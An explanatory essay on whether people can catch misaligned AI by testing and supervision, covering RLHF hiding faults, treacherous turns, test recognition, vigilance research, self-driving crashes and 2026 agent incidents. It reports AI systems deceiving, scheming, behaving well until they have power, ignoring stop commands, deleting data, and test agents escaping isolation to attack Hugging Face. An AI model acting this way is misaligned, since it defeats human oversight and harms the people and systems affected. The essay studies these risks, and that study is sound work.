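Wentworth's first example is a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, so the dashboard shows fewer of them, but customers have the same problems as before. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training AI, does something similar. People rate an AI's behaviour, and training makes highly rated behaviour more common. Some faults disappear because people notice them and mark them down,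 but the faults people regularly overlook survive, even if the AI is far too simple to plan any deception.

Other faults stay hidden because people don't know what to look for, or because the harm is slow. Wentworth imagines someone who asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator, tests it successfully, and never thinks to ask whether it could be used as a bomb. His historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. No laboratory test would have revealed the damage it did, which became apparent only after decades of large-scale use.

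He considers the objection that real organisations constantly hide problems, yet humanity has survived. He replies that wiping out humanity with twentieth-century technology was hard, and that hidden problems usually came to light only after a disaster. A commenter made what seems a better objection, that trial and error can work to varying degrees. Fields differ in how quickly and clearly they get feedback, and researchers can sometimes restate an untestable problem in a form they can test. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) asks the narrower question of whether people who already had a fairly obedient AI could improve it step by step until it accepted correction in every situation. It argues that trying this with a superintelligent system would be reckless and would probably fail.

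Holden Karnofsky, another writer on AI risk, expects warning signs but thinks they could easily be ambiguous. He compares the problem to predicting a coup, which is difficult because the plotters are hiding it. If an AI assistant sent deceptive emails, its makers would probably notice and train the behaviour away, but training would go on rewarding whatever they missed. Extra audits don't fully solve the problem, since the AI then learns what satisfies the auditors. Karnofsky also mentions a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to look as if it had grasped them, which needn't have involved any plotting.

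Test results become more ambiguous after developers try to fix an AI. If it misbehaves in ten tests out of a hundred, and in none after retraining, the developers may have fixed the problem or may have taught the AI to misbehave only in situations they don't test. They can't tell which by repeating the same tests.

### Learning from failures that people can see

Yudkowsky has argued that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, because a failure with a sufficiently powerful AI would leave no chance for a second. Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepts this but rejects the idea that people can learn nothing from earlier failures. Researchers can build and study small models of alignment failures, and can even study in advance how an AI might change its behaviour to look aligned. Christiano also thinks that in almost every field, checking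 work is much easier than doing it, which is encouraging for human supervisors.

He doubts that an AI could hide its abilities for long, because developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, and training selects against systems that hold back. By the time an AI can invent a decisive new technology, people will have seen slightly weaker systems do slightly less impressive things. This is a good reason to expect warning about AIs' abilities, but much less reason to expect warning about their goals, because an AI in Bostrom's scenario can show its abilities freely while hiding its goal.

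Christiano also concedes that there may be no "fire alarm", meaning no event that convinces everyone of the danger in time. He thinks companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary failures won't force them to solve it. He also considers it a realistic possibility that a takeover would be abrupt and leave little opportunity for resistance.

Christiano's disagreement with Wentworth is therefore narrower than the titles of their pieces suggest. Christiano describes what researchers can discover if they deliberately provoke failures and look for the causes, while Wentworth describes what happens when an organisation only trains away the behaviour it objects to. Both could be right about different laboratories, or about the same laboratory at different times.

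### What AI systems have done so far

Goertzel suggested in 2015 that researchers could look for treacherous turns in AIs well below human level, and some have now tried. *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a United States research programme on hidden behaviour in AI models, describes work in simple simulated environments where a signal or second agent stood in for the observer and the rewards favoured a turn. No treacherous turn arose from ordinary training, but the team could easily produce similar behaviour by deliberately training agents to show it.

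This counts slightly in Goertzel's favour, since the agents did not find the strategy on their own even when it would have benefited them. But Bostrom's argument is about an AI that understands its situation and plans accordingly, and simple game-playing agents are a poor test of that. The deliberately trained agents show that a learned policy can behave well in one setting and badly in another.

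Language models are closer to what Bostrom had in mind, and some have described their faults when asked. Quanta Magazine (2025) described an experiment in which researchers trained a model on examples of risky choices, such as preferring a 50% chance of $100 to a certain $50. The examples never used words like "risk", but when the researchers asked the model about its approach to decisions, it described itself as "bold" and "risk-seeking". This openness is very different from a treacherous turn, though the model had no apparent reason to hide its preference for risk.

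There is also growing evidence of worse conduct. Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory* (2025) reported research in which large models had begun to deceive people, scheme and avoid shutdown, but noted that nobody yet knew whether harm would follow. AI agents also took unauthorised actions in 2026. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

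The Astra case is the clearest recent evidence that a badly aligned AI would give itself away early. OpenAI saw the problem before the public release and gave up a planned product because of it. But the fact that the model overstepped a limit doesn't reveal why it did so. It may have been pursuing its assigned task too eagerly, which would be much less worrying than a hidden goal. If a successor passes the same tests, outsiders will need to know whether OpenAI found the cause or only stopped the behaviour.

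These cases are also a biased sample, because they come from models that were bad at hiding their behaviour or weren't trying to. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that an AI with a consistent tendency to scheme would by definition be hard to detect, since it would be working to conceal its intentions. The known cases therefore don't establish that every badly aligned AI would give itself away, only that some AIs do.

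David Wheaton argues in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* that an AI is unlikely to become deceptive in the first place, so his case doesn't depend on people detecting misbehaviour. He says an AI would need several properties, including long-term goals and an awareness of its own situation, before it could pretend to be aligned to protect a goal of its own. He thinks both are very unlikely to appear during the first stage of training, when a model learns from text, and that the properties are unlikely to develop in a dangerous order afterwards. His argument is a useful corrective to the assumption that any capable AI will scheme, but it depends on predictions about training that could fail if developers change their methods.

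### When a model recognises a test

One part of the awareness Wheaton discusses has already appeared. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported that the rate at which a model recognised it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. A single run is weak evidence of how common the change is in other models. The rise also came after the first stage of training, so it doesn't contradict Wheaton.

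An honest model may recognise a test and behave exactly as it otherwise would, so recognising a test is not in itself misconduct. But it does make the test results harder to interpret. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* lists several things that may change how a model behaves, including a reason to believe it is being tested, memory, access to tools and a role to play.

How serious this is depends on how many tests the model fails to recognise. Suppose a model's makers run 100 tests, and it behaves perfectly in every test it recognises but misbehaves in 5% of the others.

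| Share of tests recognised | Chance of a perfect record |
|---|---|
| 2% | Less than 1% |
| 21% | About 2% |
| 95% | About 77% |

If this model recognised tests at the rate seen in the 2025 experiment, testing would still expose it almost every time. Testing stops working only when the model recognises nearly every test. The table's figures hold only if the unrecognised tests are as revealing as the rest. If models recognise the most serious tests most easily, testing would fail at a much lower recognition rate.

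Observing an AI at its real work avoids part of this problem, because the work isn't a test. But an AI that knows people always watch its work has the same reason to behave well there as it does during a test.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose an observer watches an AI run a warehouse for two years and sees no sign of bad aims. Beforehand, the observer thought there was a 50% chance that the AI was trustworthy, a 25% chance that it was the stumbling kind, and a 25% chance that it would behave well until it had the power to do otherwise. If a stumbling AI has a 10% chance of giving itself away each month, it has only about an 8% chance of getting through two years undetected. The other two kinds would certainly show no sign of bad aims in that time.

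| Kind of AI | Chance at the start | Chance after two clean years |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 50% | 65% |
| Bad, and would have stumbled | 25% | 3% |
| Bad, and behaves well until it has power | 25% | 32% |

The clean record has nearly ruled out a bad AI that gives itself away, so the observer is right to trust the AI more than before. But it has also raised the chance that the AI is a bad one that doesn't give itself away. On these assumptions, the chance that the AI is trustworthy never rises above two-thirds, however many clean years follow. Someone who starts out thinking that nearly all bad AIs give themselves away can reasonably end up almost certain that the AI is trustworthy, so two observers with identical records may disagree completely about what to do next.

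If Goertzel is right, observers should watch an AI most closely at the beginning, take small slips seriously, and relax gradually as its record grows. Relaxing would be a mistake if Bostrom is right, because the extra power people give the AI as a reward for good behaviour removes its reason to behave. Watching would still be useful, because an AI that cooperates for as long as people can stop it does honest work in the meantime. Keeping the ability to stop it therefore matters more than the length of its record.

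The sincere AI's record is an accurate guide to how it acts with the options it has had, but not to how it will act when those options change. The warehouse operator should therefore start a new record whenever the AI gets a new tool, a new permission or a much more capable version. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, from the companion site to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, recommends looking at how AIs behave in strange and high-pressure situations, because ordinary use mainly shows what training made them look like. The operator would learn very little about how the AI behaves in such situations from a third quiet year in the same warehouse.

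## How well do people notice a machine going wrong?

How well an observer protects against a machine's mistakes depends on how likely they are to notice each one. Psychologists have measured this since the 1940s, mostly with people watching radar screens, control panels and aircraft instruments. Crashes of partly or fully automated cars provide a harsher test, and the cars' records can show what the machine did and where its supervisor was looking.

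### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory divides an observer's judgements into four outcomes. A hit is a harmful action that the observer flags, and a miss is one they let through. A false alarm is a harmless action that they flag, and a correct rejection is one they ignore. Someone who flags everything never misses, so a high hit rate shows skill only when the false alarm rate is low.

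Suppose an AI takes 10,000 actions, ten of which are harmful. The observer catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. That gives 8 hits and about 200 false alarms, so only 8 of roughly 208 alarms are real. If π is the share of actions that are harmful, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

πh ÷ (πh + (1 − π)f).

When one action in a thousand is harmful, about 4% of the observer's alarms are correct. If one action in ten were harmful, about 82% of the same observer's alarms would be correct.

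At ten minutes each, checking 208 alarms takes nearly 35 hours, and all but 80 minutes of that goes on harmless actions. Most people doing this would start to demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm. The cost of doing so can be calculated in the standard model, where harmful actions look more suspicious on average than harmless ones but the two groups overlap. How well an observer can tell the groups apart is

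d′ = z(h) − z(f),

where z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For this observer, d′ is about 2.9. In the table it stays at 2.9 throughout, and only the observer's threshold for raising an alarm changes.

| Threshold | Harmless actions flagged | Harmful actions caught, of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 9.5 | 999 | 1% |
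| Middle | 2% | 8 | 200 | 4% |
| High | 0.1% | 4.2 | 10 | 30% |

The observer with the high threshold has a manageable job but misses more than half of the harmful actions. This can be a sensible choice. To keep total costs down, an observer should flag an action only when the evidence favours harm by more than

((1 − π) ÷ π) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

When one action in a thousand is harmful, harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 999 to one. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the evidence has to favour harm by about 100 to one before the observer raises an alarm. If a miss would be a catastrophe, the threshold should be much lower, and the observer's employer has to pay for many wasted checks.

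### Rare faults and long watches

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for a tool in cluttered pictures resembling luggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that many of these misses were hasty key presses, which people corrected when the experiment let them. Later work with harder pictures still found many misses, so haste seems to be only part of the explanation.

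People also miss more once they have been watching for a while. In the 1940s, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why its radar operators were missing submarines, so the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a simple imitation of their job. A pointer moved around a blank dial in small steps, one per second. Occasionally it took a double step, and the volunteer had to press a key. Over a two-hour watch, the volunteers missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and 26% to 28% in each of the next three half hours.

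Bainbridge (1983, *Ironies of Automation*) cited Mackworth's research for the claim that even a highly motivated person can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that people can't monitor for unlikely faults and that automatic alarms have to do it. Mackworth's experiment supports a weaker claim, since his volunteers got worse early but then levelled off, and were still catching nearly three-quarters of the signals at the end. But they had 24 signals an hour to keep them interested, while someone supervising a reliable machine may wait months for a fault.

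The decline in vigilance has replicated well in laboratories, although psychologists disagree about its cause. In many tasks, both hits and false alarms fall as the watch goes on, which suggests that people become less willing to report a signal but can still detect it. In other tasks, the ability to detect signals declines. Parasuraman (1979) found this when events came quickly and volunteers had to compare each one with something held in memory. Reminding people how serious a miss would be might make them more willing to report signals, but would do little to restore their ability to detect them.

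### When the machine usually works

Automation complacency means that people check an automated system less because they have seen it work well. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested it in 1993 with a flight simulation. Volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system handled engine faults, and they were supposed to step in whenever it missed one. When the system's reliability stayed constant, they caught about a third of its failures. When its reliability alternated between high and low, they caught about four-fifths. When monitoring the system was their only task, they caught nearly all of them.

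The last result is the most encouraging in this literature because it shows that the volunteers could see the failures, and missed them because they had reasonably decided to look elsewhere. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), reviewing the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, found the same effect in experts and novices, and found that practice alone did not remove it. They attributed it mainly to how people divide their attention between tasks. Giving a supervisor nothing else to do may not solve the problem, though, because bored people tend to find another task.

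Even someone who is looking may not understand what they see. Understanding is one part of situation awareness, along with perceiving what is happening and anticipating what comes next. Endsley and Kiris (1995) had volunteers make navigation decisions with different amounts of help from a computer, which then failed. People who had left the decisions entirely to the computer took longer to make their own once it failed. They had perceived the basic facts about as well as the others but had understood them less well. Checking that people are looking at the screen may not reveal this problem.

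Bainbridge had described the same problem in chemical plants and power stations. Operators who ran a process by hand came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly takes over from automatic control has had no such preparation and may be out of practice, yet needs more skill than usual because something is wrong.

She also questions what monitoring can achieve even when the operator pays perfect attention. Companies install a computer because it can decide faster and take more into account than a person, so the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Automatic control may also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. For example, if a controller keeps opening a valve to make up for a leak, the pressure holds steady and the operator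 sees a normal reading until the valve is fully open. Having operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation*, revisited these problems about 30 years later with case studies from three fields. They found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the problems remained. Case studies of trouble are weaker support than an experiment because they reveal little about how often supervision goes well. Bainbridge's general point, that a more reliable machine gives its supervisor less practice and less reason to watch it, has held up better than the half-hour limit.

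### Checking work that looks finished

These findings come from people watching dials and simulated aircraft. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 people supervising an AI coding agent. Each participant used the agent for six short programming tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with a failure that the automatic checks reported, and one with a defect that the checks missed. The researchers told participants beforehand that the checks covered only basic functions and that passing them did not guarantee a correct program.

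Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and in 18 of 35 in the second. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix it, they rated their confidence that they had met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so a manager would have learned little by asking them whether the work was sound.

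Most of the failures happened despite some effort to check. In 65 of the 71 tasks, people did some checking beyond what the study required. But in 23 tasks they only did general checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, the program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Running the example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Someone had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund and checking that the balance came to zero. In 35 tasks people did produce evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant.

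Between the rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. People checked about as often in the second round as in the first, but they recognised the defect more often. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, but programming skill did. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%.

People seemed more alert after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. It looks as if one success made people complacent again, but those 11 tasks came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Across the whole study, people fixed about two in five silent defects whether or not they had already seen a visible failure.

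The tasks were short. The share of defects people fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Checking a program also differs from watching a robot, because the program doesn't change during the check and the checker can run it again. The study probably made faults easier to catch than they would be at work, because two-thirds of the agent's solutions were faulty. Someone supervising a good agent might see a fault in one task out of a hundred and have much less reason to look for it.

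Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, expect the problem to grow as people use agents for longer. They describe "approval fatigue", in which people who are constantly asked for permission stop reading what they approve. They also argue that supervising an AI weakens the skills needed to supervise it, and that training the AI could make this worse. If developers treat each approval as a sign of good work, a tired supervisor's quick approvals will reward the AI for plans that are easy to skim.

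In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that people using a search engine judge the results it returns, while people using an agent are asked to authorise a chain of actions that is already under way. The difference is real, but it doesn't show how fast supervisors lose their skills or whether they can recover them. The evidence for short lapses of attention is much stronger than the evidence for lasting decline, which so far relies partly on people's own accounts and on studies of other kinds of AI use.

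### The last six seconds in Tempe

Automated driving is the best physical test of human supervision, because thousands of people have supervised it and investigators examine the worst failures in detail. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with one operator in the driver's seat. It hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crossing.

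The official accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash from the car's logs and cameras. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour when its radar first detected Herzberg. Its other main sensor in this crash was lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

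| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Driving normally | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects an unknown object and predicts that it will stay still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
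| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second, without an alert | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
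| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 miles per hour | Starts to steer left |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It also couldn't predict that a pedestrian would cross there, although Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and operators reported occasionally meeting people who did. Uber deliberately added the one-second delay before braking because it worried that the car would brake or swerve violently for hazards that weren't there. For the same reason, it set a high threshold for the software to react and relied on the operator to respond to hazards the software missed.

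The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 70 feet. The radar detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet away. Someone who recognised the danger then would have had roughly four seconds before they needed to brake, and someone who recognised it at 243 feet, 3.9 seconds before the impact, would have had about two and a half. The car's video shows her only in the last two seconds, which would have left less than one second to react, but investigators who visited the road at the same time of night could see much further than the video shows.

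Earlier in the same trip, the car had alerted the operator that it was about to hand over control, and she had taken the wheel three seconds later. She could therefore respond to an alarm in a reasonable time, but three seconds would have been enough only if the alarm had sounded at about the time the sensors first detected Herzberg. The actual alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to respond.

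Phone records show that the operator was streaming a television programme throughout the drive. She was looking down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, she had looked away for 26.5 seconds and nothing had happened. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber had given her an award for her performance the previous autumn.

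The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and called it a typical effect of automation complacency. It also blamed Uber, which had a camera pointing at the operator but rarely reviewed the recordings. Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one less than five months before the crash, when other companies such as Cruise used two, according to Fortune (2019). A second person might not have seen Herzberg either, but would have made the operator less likely to watch television.

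Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, the braking system avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour before impact in the other three. The simulations assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but a British research centre got similar results on a test track. The failure in Tempe therefore had less to do with the difficulty of seeing a pedestrian than with Uber's decision to rely on one bored person to brake if its software didn't.

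### Twenty-five seconds in 37 minutes

Unlike professional operators, owners of cars with driver assistance often don't think of supervision as their job. In May 2016, a Tesla drove under the trailer of a lorry turning across a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. The car was on Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay alert. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the NTSB's 2017 report found that the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

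The car had shown the driver a warning seven times. He responded enough to clear the warnings, then let go of the wheel again. This was a sensible response to a nuisance, but it left the car badly supervised. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimated that the lorry should have been visible to him for at least seven seconds. Autopilot's emergency braking was not designed for traffic crossing ahead, so he was the only safeguard against this kind of accident.

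The 25 seconds are a rough measure of attention. The car measured force on the steering wheel, so it would have missed a hand resting lightly, and a driver can watch the road with both hands in his lap. The NTSB criticised the method for this reason. However, investigators found no sign that the driver tried to avoid a large vehicle in daylight, which is consistent with him paying little attention.

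### Supervisors who prevent accidents

Crash reports understate how well human supervisors perform, because they leave out the accidents supervisors prevent. The best evidence on those accidents comes from Waymo, Google's sister company, which runs driverless taxis. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix with trained operators in the cars, and a further 65,000 miles without them. Whenever an operator took over, Waymo simulated what would have happened otherwise. It counted 18 actual contacts with other road users or objects, and 29 more in the simulations.

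So the operators seem to have prevented more contacts than happened. The 29 cases depend on Waymo's own simulations, including its assumptions about how other drivers would have reacted. The figure of 29 out of 47 is also not a catch rate, because an operator can do little about being hit from behind while stationary. Even so, it would be hard to attribute the result to luck. These operators had training, and Waymo kept checking their work.

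Uber's record also includes a useful intervention. Apart from the crash in Tempe, the NTSB lists 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving test cars between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. In one of the other four, the operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle in the car's lane and hit a parked car instead.

Tesla again used human supervisors when it started a taxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. An employee called a safety monitor sat in the front passenger seat and could stop the car. The news site Electrek counted 14 crashes in Tesla's reports to the regulator by mid-January 2026, and estimated that the cars had driven 800,000 miles by then. Tesla withheld its descriptions of the crashes, so outsiders can't tell how many a monitor could have prevented. They also don't know how many other crashes the monitors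 did prevent, so they can't separate the monitors' skill from the quality of the cars.

The difference between Phoenix and Tempe suggests that the chance of noticing depends heavily on how an organisation treats its observers. It also depends on how much time they have. A person supervising a car has a few seconds, while some software agents finish before anyone could react.

### What a whole fleet reveals

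Waymo's taxis now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. In a Waymo study of 56.7 million driverless miles, Kusano and colleagues (2025) reported 92% fewer crashes injuring pedestrians than expected for human drivers over the same distance. A machine can therefore be safe without a supervisor on board, although the figures are Waymo's own. Passengers, other road users, the authorities and Waymo's own data systems must detect the remaining faults.

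American drivers must stop when a school bus is letting children on or off, and many buses carry cameras that record anyone who drives past. In November 2025, the Austin school district told Waymo that these cameras had recorded its cars illegally passing stopped buses 19 times since the start of the school year. NHTSA had already opened an inquiry in October, after a video from Atlanta showed the same behaviour. In December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles, which meant sending them all an update.

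This is much better detection than the operator in Tempe managed, and nobody had to be especially vigilant. All the cars run the same software, so they share its faults, and a fault keeps recurring until somebody notices a pattern. If a fault occurs on average once every million miles, the owner of a single car driven 12,000 miles a year would wait about 83 years to see it. In a fleet that covers two million miles a week, it would occur about twice a week. Even if witnesses reported only one case in ten, the chance of at least one report after 19 cases would be about 86%.

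But correcting the problem went less smoothly than detecting it. Five of the 19 violations happened after Waymo had told the district that it had updated the software. The district asked the company to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school, and Waymo refused. The district had noticed and understood the problem but had no power to stop it. It was still reporting new violations in January 2026, after the recall, and the NTSB opened its own investigation that month.

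Nobody was hurt in the violations the district reported, but finding faults this way can take years and many crashes, as it did with Tesla's Autopilot. In August 2021, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 11 crashes, the first in January 2018, in which Teslas using driver assistance had hit vehicles at emergency scenes. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to add stronger checks on the driver's attention. In 2024, NHTSA reported finding 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard. Each of those drivers missed one event. NHTSA could see the pattern clearly by looking at all the crashes together, but the recall came almost six years after the first one.

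Fleets therefore help people notice faults that repeat, do limited harm each time and leave a record that someone collects. They don't protect against a fault that causes a disaster the first time it appears. A laboratory with one robot, or a company with one AI running its only chemical plant, can't learn from a fleet unless other sites run the same system and share their records. Otherwise it has to rely on the person in the room, who will probably do well if the work keeps them busy watching and they know what a failure looks like, and much less well after a year in which nothing has gone wrong.

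## Have people caught and stopped AI agents in time?

When software agents went wrong in 2026, people had anywhere from a few seconds to several weeks to step in, and they often failed to stop the agents in both the shortest and the longest cases. A few seconds was too short for anyone to react, but in the cases that lasted weeks, either nobody was looking or the people who saw the warning signs misjudged them.

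### What 695 public incidents contain

Canwen Wang, Qing Xiao and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University based *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* on two public databases of AI incidents, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, an "agentic" label, and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They read the news reports behind each one and excluded 255 because the system wasn't an agent, it caused no actual failure or harm, or the failure didn't arise in its dealings with people.

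They sorted the remaining 695 incidents into 12 types of failure, and an incident could count under several types. They also recorded how autonomous the agent was. Autonomy was low if a person took part in each of the agent's contributions, and high if the agent led the work while people only delegated, approved or observed. Two researchers coded 139 of the incidents independently. Their agreement on the types of failure ranged from 0.74 to 0.93, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

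Four of the 12 types concern catching and correcting an agent's mistakes.

| Failure | All incidents (695) | Low autonomy (453) | High autonomy (242) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it had effects | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| The failure was visible, but there was no time to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person failed | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| Nobody could effectively repair the harm | 42 | 22 | 20 |

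Wang and colleagues warn that these are counts of reported cases, not rates. The 152 unnoticed errors therefore don't mean that people miss 22% of agents' mistakes. The search also missed some reported cases. The researchers checked 280 of the records it had left out and found that 23 belonged in the study. If the other left-out records are similar, the search missed about 230 incidents and found roughly three-quarters of the relevant ones.

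The contrast is largest in the second row, where 54 of the 60 cases are high-autonomy. High-autonomy incidents make up 35% of the total, so an even spread would give about 21. The researchers draw no conclusion about how common the problem is, and they note that the high-autonomy incidents are mostly recent and involve more capable systems. But a skew in this direction is to be expected, because an agent that completes many steps between check-ins can finish before anyone looks.

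### Nine seconds and two hundred emails

The company Lovable has an AI agent that builds web applications. The agent wrote a login check backwards, so that it blocked the people it should have admitted and let in everyone else. More than 170 applications went online with the fault, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. Anyone could have seen the problem by trying to log in both with and without an account, but nobody looked for it before the applications were published.

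In the clearest case of too little time, a coding agent doing a routine job for a company called PocketOS deleted the company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. In that time, a person watching the screen would have had to read the command, realise that it affected the live system and stop it. The operator in Tempe had only about six seconds to avoid a pedestrian, but she could have recognised a pedestrian at a glance. The PocketOS case failed at the fourth step, stopping the action in time, and more attentive supervision would probably not have helped.

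An alignment director at Meta, who was probably as well qualified as anyone to supervise an AI agent, had more time to intervene. She saw an agent called OpenClaw start deleting large numbers of her emails, understood at once that this was wrong, and sent repeated stop commands from her phone. The agent carried on, and had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails by the time she got to her computer and ended the process. The first three steps worked, but the fourth failed because the stop commands, the only control she had within reach, had no effect.

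In an incident closer to physical action, an Australian telecommunications company's software agent kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake, even while staff were trying to stop it. Stopping the agent could not bring back the people and equipment it had already sent out.

Wang and colleagues found that people who regained control of an agent usually did so by some means other than the channel they used to instruct it. In one case, a man in Germany was away from home when his Alexa speaker started playing music at full volume at 2 am. He couldn't stop it from his phone, so neighbours called the police, who went into the flat and unplugged it. This is mildly encouraging for robots, because their power can also be cut. But a robot that loses power while holding something heavy may drop it, and someone has to be close enough to reach the switch.

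People can't always undo an agent's mistake, even a small one. While exploring a booking system, one agent removed someone other than its user from a waiting list. When the user asked it to undo this, it reported that it couldn't restore the person's place. That person had never used the agent and had no way to give it instructions.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. It had disabled some of their safeguards to measure their full ability, and meant to isolate them from the internet. The models reached it anyway and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that study AI risk, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

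The attack followed several warnings. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and the internet. The people who later handled the security response did not know how significant this was. OpenAI's technical report describes a monitoring tool raising an alert about unusual network activity on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to a test and saw agents passing messages to each other, but the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the run.

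The agents' activity then caused an internal service to fail late on 4 July. After another alert on 5 July, responders found that agents had gained control of the service. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known weaknesses. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to reach the internet.

These failures happened at different steps. In May, somebody saw the behaviour, but the people who could act on it didn't learn how important it was. In June, the responders understood much of what was happening but not how dangerous it was. In July, they intervened, but the correction didn't last. Hugging Face's systems were first compromised on 11 July, two weeks after the June alert, so human reaction speed can't explain why nobody prevented the compromise. Stopping the June run might not have prevented it, because OpenAI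 could have started another test with the same model.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The public depends heavily on OpenAI's own account of these signals. According to Fortune (2026), the company asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the May sighting and the June decision. OpenAI seems unlikely to have invented those embarrassing details, but its account may be incomplete.

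### The victim noticed first

Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits software that uses a language model to separate real threats from noise in the company's security records. The software connected several signals and flagged the intrusion. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's later technical report by the Italian website noze, puts the agents' first action on 9 July and their last on 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team cut off network access.

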